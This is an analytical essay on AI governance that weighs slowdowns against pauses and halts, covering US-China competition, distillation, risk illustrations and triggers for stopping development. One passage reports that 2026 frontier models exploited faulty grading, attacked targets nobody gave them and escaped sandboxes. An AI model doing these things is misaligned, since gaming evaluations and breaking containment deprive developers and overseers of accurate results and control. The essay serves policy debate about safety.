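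ChinaTalk reaches a different conclusion about longer release delays. If drafting behind American companies moves Chinese companies forward by about six months, and American companies hold each new model back for six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. The true gap would probably stay the same and might widen. But because research continues during a release delay, the delay protects the lead without using any of it for safety. It could be combined with input limits to make up for some of the lead lost to them.

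Recent events are some evidence that Chinese companies depend on American ones. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, better safeguards against distillation have helped delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. Since 19 November, an American rule has restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power in overseas data centres. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses this access completely.

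These reports rely on unnamed sources, and Moonshot denies that its latest model's gains came from distillation. The effects will also differ between companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), says Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to build systems on its chips. He calls 2027 a critical year for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs.

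Distillation may also be hard to stop. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, mostly by hiding the model's full reasoning. ChinaTalk replies that a model's actions remain visible when it writes code or runs tests on a customer's computer. Chinese companies could train on those actions, and programming is the skill that matters most for automating AI research.

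The AI Futures Project thinks that an American slowdown can gain at most about a year without Chinese cooperation, whereas an international agreement could gain years or decades. It doesn't conclude that racing is safer in the meantime. American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined foreign government, so if they reached superhuman AI at full speed, China might steal it almost immediately. If they slowed down and used the time to improve security, they might end up with a larger lead than if they had raced.

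## Whether slowing only postpones the decision to stop

If the United States slows down for a year and uses the time to secure its data centres, the dangerous models arrive a year later, and somebody still has to decide whether to build them. People who want a full halt see this as the main flaw in slowing down. They argue that AI still reaches the dangerous level, in steps so small that no single one seems worth refusing.

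Many supporters of a slowdown accept that AI will keep advancing. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, told Axios that development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. It would still end in superintelligence. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, as saying that most of the signers he knows want a temporary slowdown, to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate".

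Suppose each new model adds a 3% chance of catastrophe, and a regulator approves any model that adds less than 5%. The regulator will approve every model, and after ten of them the total risk will be 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. A regulator that limited the total to 10% would have to refuse the fourth model. Spreading the ten approvals over six years instead of two doesn't reduce the total risk unless safety work lowers the risk per model in the meantime.

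A temporary halt has the same problem, because development resumes when it ends. The value of either approach depends on how much people get done before AI reaches the dangerous level.

### Six years either way

Let safety researchers find the methods that would make the dangerous level safe at a constant rate of 20% a year. The chance that they have succeeded after t years is then

1 − e^(−0.2t)

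If AI is two years from the dangerous level, they have a 33% chance of succeeding in time. At one-third speed, AI takes six years to reach that level, and their chance rises to 70%. A four-year halt followed by two years at full speed also takes six years, so their chance is the same.

In this example, postponement more than doubles the chance of success, whichever measure causes the delay. The critics' complaint is about the other 30% of cases, in which AI reaches the dangerous level before the methods are ready and neither plan requires developers to stop.

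A slowdown and a halt give different results if safety research gets more productive as models improve. Suppose the research's annual success rate rises steadily from 10% with today's models to 30% with models at the dangerous level. The slowdown still gives a 70% chance of success, but the result of the halt depends on when it begins. The results also differ if the slowdown or halt collapses early, or if developers catch up after a halt using the overhang.

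| Assumption | One-third speed | Four-year halt |
|---|---|---|
| Constant success rate | 70% | 70% |
| Better models help, halt begins now | 70% | 55% |
| Better models help, halt begins halfway | 70% | 70% |
| Better models help, halt begins just before the danger | 70% | 80% |
| Constant rate, either brake collapses after two years | 49% | 55% |
| Constant rate, double-speed progress after the halt | 70% | 63% |

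If the halt and the slowdown both break down after two years, the halt does better because it has delayed AI by two years, while the slowdown has delayed it by only 16 months.

People disagree about how much alignment research benefits from better models. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose model to study, and mostly produced theory, philosophical arguments and toy experiments. Some opponents of a pause expect research to stagnate like that again. But the field was tiny then, and researchers in a pause today would have models capable enough to break into other companies' servers, and could learn from them for quite a while.

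### The forum debate of 2026

After the 2026 incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, people on online forums argued about whether to ask for a pause or a slowdown. One writer wanted to stretch the amount of progress made in 2025 over five to ten years. Governments would start the slowdown as soon as they could and continue it until someone developed superintelligence, without having to time it exactly or choose an end date.

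If 2025's pace counts as full speed in the illustration, AI would take 10 to 20 years to reach the dangerous level, and safety researchers would have an 86% to 98% chance of succeeding in time. A slowdown that severe is close to a halt. Ball's version would be faster than today's pace, so people who favour "slowing down" may want very different things.

One critic replied that the usual doubts about a pause apply just as much to continuing. A developer that keeps going has to know that this is safe, just as it would before ending a pause, and the critic argued that the only extra evidence it gets is whether everyone is still alive. The critic also argued that the right speed is as hard to choose as the right moment to pause. So little effort has gone into theoretical work on alignment that it may not need better models, and if it does, governments could end the pause and proceed slowly. The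 critic thought a pause would be simpler to implement and enforce, but admitted that a slowdown might be easier, since hardly anyone had worked out what one would look like.

The point about evidence is overstated. OpenAI and Anthropic learned in 2026 that their models exploit faulty grading, attack targets nobody gave them and find ways out of sandboxes. They could not have learned all of this from much weaker models. But such discoveries prevent a catastrophe only if they can lead a developer to stop, and they never would in a slowdown that simply continues until superintelligence arrives.

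Another participant would accept a slowdown only if progress stopped completely at each level until there was broad agreement that scientists understood the most powerful existing models, and ideally that society knew how to deal with them. When someone compared aligning future AI today to making jetliners safe while engineers were still building turboprops, the participant answered that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet. If the most complex AI is always more complex than any AI people understand, understanding never catches up, even when progress is slow.

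This proposal does answer the objection that slowing only postpones the decision to stop, because somebody has to make a decision at every level. But researchers are far from fully understanding even today's models, so the first stop could last many years and build up a large overhang. Governments would also have to define "broad agreement" so that a few dissenters or companies couldn't exploit the definition.

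Supporters of a global shutdown also disagree with supporters of a "controlled takeoff", in which governments let research continue slowly and use AI for much of the safety work. The two plans have a lot in common. Both require countries to put their chips where others can monitor them, which may be the hardest step politically. Most supporters of a shutdown also want superintelligence eventually, and once the international body in charge started to approve new models, the result would look much like a controlled takeoff. Some supporters of a controlled takeoff would accept a short shutdown first.

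Supporters of a slowdown and supporters of a shutdown disagree mainly about whether people can control AI systems capable enough to do the hard parts of safety research, and about how long an agreement would last before a change of government or a quarrel ended it. Supporters of a shutdown add that it would protect researchers' judgement. Under a slowdown, a company may still be in a hurry to sell its next model while it decides whether its safeguards are good enough, so it will be tempted to conclude that they are when the evidence is unclear.

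### Why some slowdowns might achieve more than others

One of the co-authors of *AI 2040* has published his own rough odds of a great future under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A well-run ten-year slowdown that follows *AI 2040* | 95% |
| A uniform ten-year slowdown through harsh compute caps | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

Both slowdowns last ten years, so the difference between them comes from how people use the time. The uniform caps include no exception for safety research, because regulators can't tell it apart from capability research. In the well-run version, developers reach more capable models fairly early, while it is still safe, and those models do much of the safety research.

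He also thinks researchers have to study the right kind of AI. If the world had slowed down for years before the invention of the transformer, researchers would have had to throw away most of what they learned. A well-run slowdown also lets developers accept a high "safety tax" by choosing a safer but less efficient design, such as a model with readable reasoning that needs more chips. For these reasons, he thinks a good five-year slowdown could reduce the risk far more than a ten-year one that stopped AI at a low level of capability.

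The formula from the illustration shows how much better the time would have to be used. If a great future depended only on safety research succeeding in time, ten well-run years would need to produce

ln 0.05 / ln 0.50 = 4.3

times as much safety progress as ten years under uniform caps. This is plausible if AI does most of the research, but nobody has shown that it can.

These are one person's guesses about a plan he helped to write, and the 95% applies only if everything is done well. Another member of the team estimates a 50% chance that the slowdown fails within ten years. If that is right, and failure leaves the odds at 20%, the well-run plan has a 58% chance overall and the uniform caps have 35%. The uniform caps would still do more than postpone the same outcome. But he warns that a badly managed slowdown could make things worse, for instance by using up an American lead while the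 world's stock of chips grew.

### Making somebody decide

A critic of *AI 2040* objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding what to forbid. In an episode set in 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators are alarmed because safety cases rely on testing a model before people use it, but Chinese regulators see no problem. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who bargain, threaten and yell at each other until they agree on a ban.

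The critic says that countries sign agreements to escape contests like this, and cites the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. There is also no clear signal of a dangerous takeoff comparable to a missile launch detected by radar. The sign might be a consensus among experts who are notorious for disagreeing. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better procedure, but he thinks even a loosely structured agreement would significantly improve on the present situation. The critic doubts that any procedure would suit both countries.

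One solution is to have development stop when people can't agree on whether to continue. Under an ordinary slowdown, it continues unless someone stops it. Carlsmith thinks it would be reasonable to make it illegal to proceed unless a neutral third party certifies that a developer has met clear safety standards.

The illustration gives an idea of how valuable such a stop could be. Suppose developers run at full speed for two years and then stop at the dangerous level if the safety methods aren't ready. The stop breaks down at a rate of 10% a year and researchers succeed at a rate of 20%, so they have a two-in-three chance of finishing before it fails. The total chance of success is

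0.33 + 0.67 × 2/3 = 0.78

This is better than the 70% from slowing to one-third speed with no stop at the end. Slowing and then stopping gives 90%, because the slowdown makes it less likely that anyone will need the stop. But these numbers depend on regulators recognising the dangerous level. If they miss it more than about 17% of the time, slowing alone does better than stopping alone.

Governments could choose the warning signs in advance. To detect a takeoff, felipecalerof would combine measures of how much AI multiplies researchers' productivity, what share of a company's compute goes to using AI in its own research, and how fast scores on Epoch AI's index are rising. Because officials may react too slowly, he suggests "circuit-breakers", limits that take effect automatically when a measurement crosses a threshold.

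Even with a numerical trigger, people can disagree about whether it has been met. A rule might halve a company's research compute once AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress. METR's range for Anthropic's speed-up was 1.3 to 3 times, so Anthropic could have cited the lower end and its critics the upper end. The rule would have to state which estimate counts, who makes it, and what happens if the company withholds the data. A cautious government could use the upper end unless the company proved that the true figure was lower.

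felipecalerof's alternative is a schedule drawn up in advance, under which the limits tighten or loosen by default unless officials override it. If the default is to tighten, a government that can't reach a decision brakes harder. The release agreement in *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* also tightens by default, but only up to a ceiling, so it never turns into a stop.

A law can also set a date after which development needs permission. In a 2023 debate about pausing AI, one contributor wanted every country to pass a law that, starting in 2025, would ban training or deploying systems larger than GPT-4 unless an international body had reviewed them. If governments had failed to create that body, the ban would have applied anyway. Such a law would give companies that want to continue a reason to help create the body, though they might prefer to spend their money on getting the law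 repealed.

The conditions for resuming matter as much as what triggers a stop. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic set their own conditions and judged for themselves whether they had met them. A law imposing a binding stop would have to specify what evidence is needed to resume, which independent body judges it, and what happens if that body is unsure. Otherwise the stop may end just because people have lost patience.

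The AI Futures Project would make resuming development the main decision. It suggests starting with a temporary pause because that is simplest, whereas people usually imagine a government starting with mild limits and ending with a halt. Development would resume under compute minimums or an age rule once auditors were ready, and a risk ceiling could follow later. The group might skip the pause if catastrophic capabilities seemed far enough away.

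Its plan would also let the United States relax its risk limit if China sped up, even if the models were no safer. That might be sensible for a country acting alone, but a company could then argue for looser limits by exaggerating China's progress.

### Whether early brakes make stopping easier

Even people who want a halt often expect to reach it in stages. Scher and colleagues, for example, describe steps that build up to their full treaty. Nuclear arms control similarly began with limits, and later treaties added reductions. One supporter of a shutdown argues that governments would be only two or three steps away from it if they had carried out all of *AI 2040*.

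The AI Futures Project expects early limits to set a precedent and to teach governments and companies how to apply stronger ones. felipecalerof thinks starting with weak restrictions has a political advantage, since people will accept them more easily and officials can tighten them as evidence comes in. He also gives the counterargument that a government with the power to slow AI may use it when another policy would work better, so it may be wiser to wait until that power is needed.

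Others worry about wasting political support. If a government slows AI too early and with no visible result, people may conclude that slowing was pointless and refuse stronger measures later. Carlsmith warns that badly designed limits could cause a backlash or polarise the issue without making AI safer. Some advocates of a shutdown fear that even advice to "proceed with caution" is harmful, because a politician who was ready to stop AI may settle for caution after hearing experts recommend it.

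There is little evidence either way. The failed 2023 call for a six-month pause doesn't seem to have discredited the idea, since more than 1,300 people at the frontier companies asked for the ability to slow down three years later. But the call cost nobody anything, and a law that cost companies billions of dollars and prevented no obvious disaster would be a much harder test.

Whether slowing only postpones the decision to stop depends largely on whether it creates the means to enforce a halt. To enforce a rule that reserves 70% of compute for customers, a government needs auditors inside each company and records of what the chips are doing. It could use the same auditors and records to raise the share to 100%, which would halt training. Longer gaps between releases can be enforced without auditors or records, so after five years of them a government would know little more about stopping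 a training run than it did at the start. Anthropic learns something about holding back a model from the 14-day wait it adopted, but the wait gives no one else the means to make the company hold one back.

The AI Futures Project would start with pilots, especially a rule that reserves 5% to 20% of compute for published safety research. The government could also test ways of verifying compute use without limiting it yet. These tests would use up very little political support and still build most of what a halt needs. They wouldn't remove felipecalerof's worry about the hammer, because officials who can see every large training run and have the authority to stop one could use that authority to punish a company they dislike.
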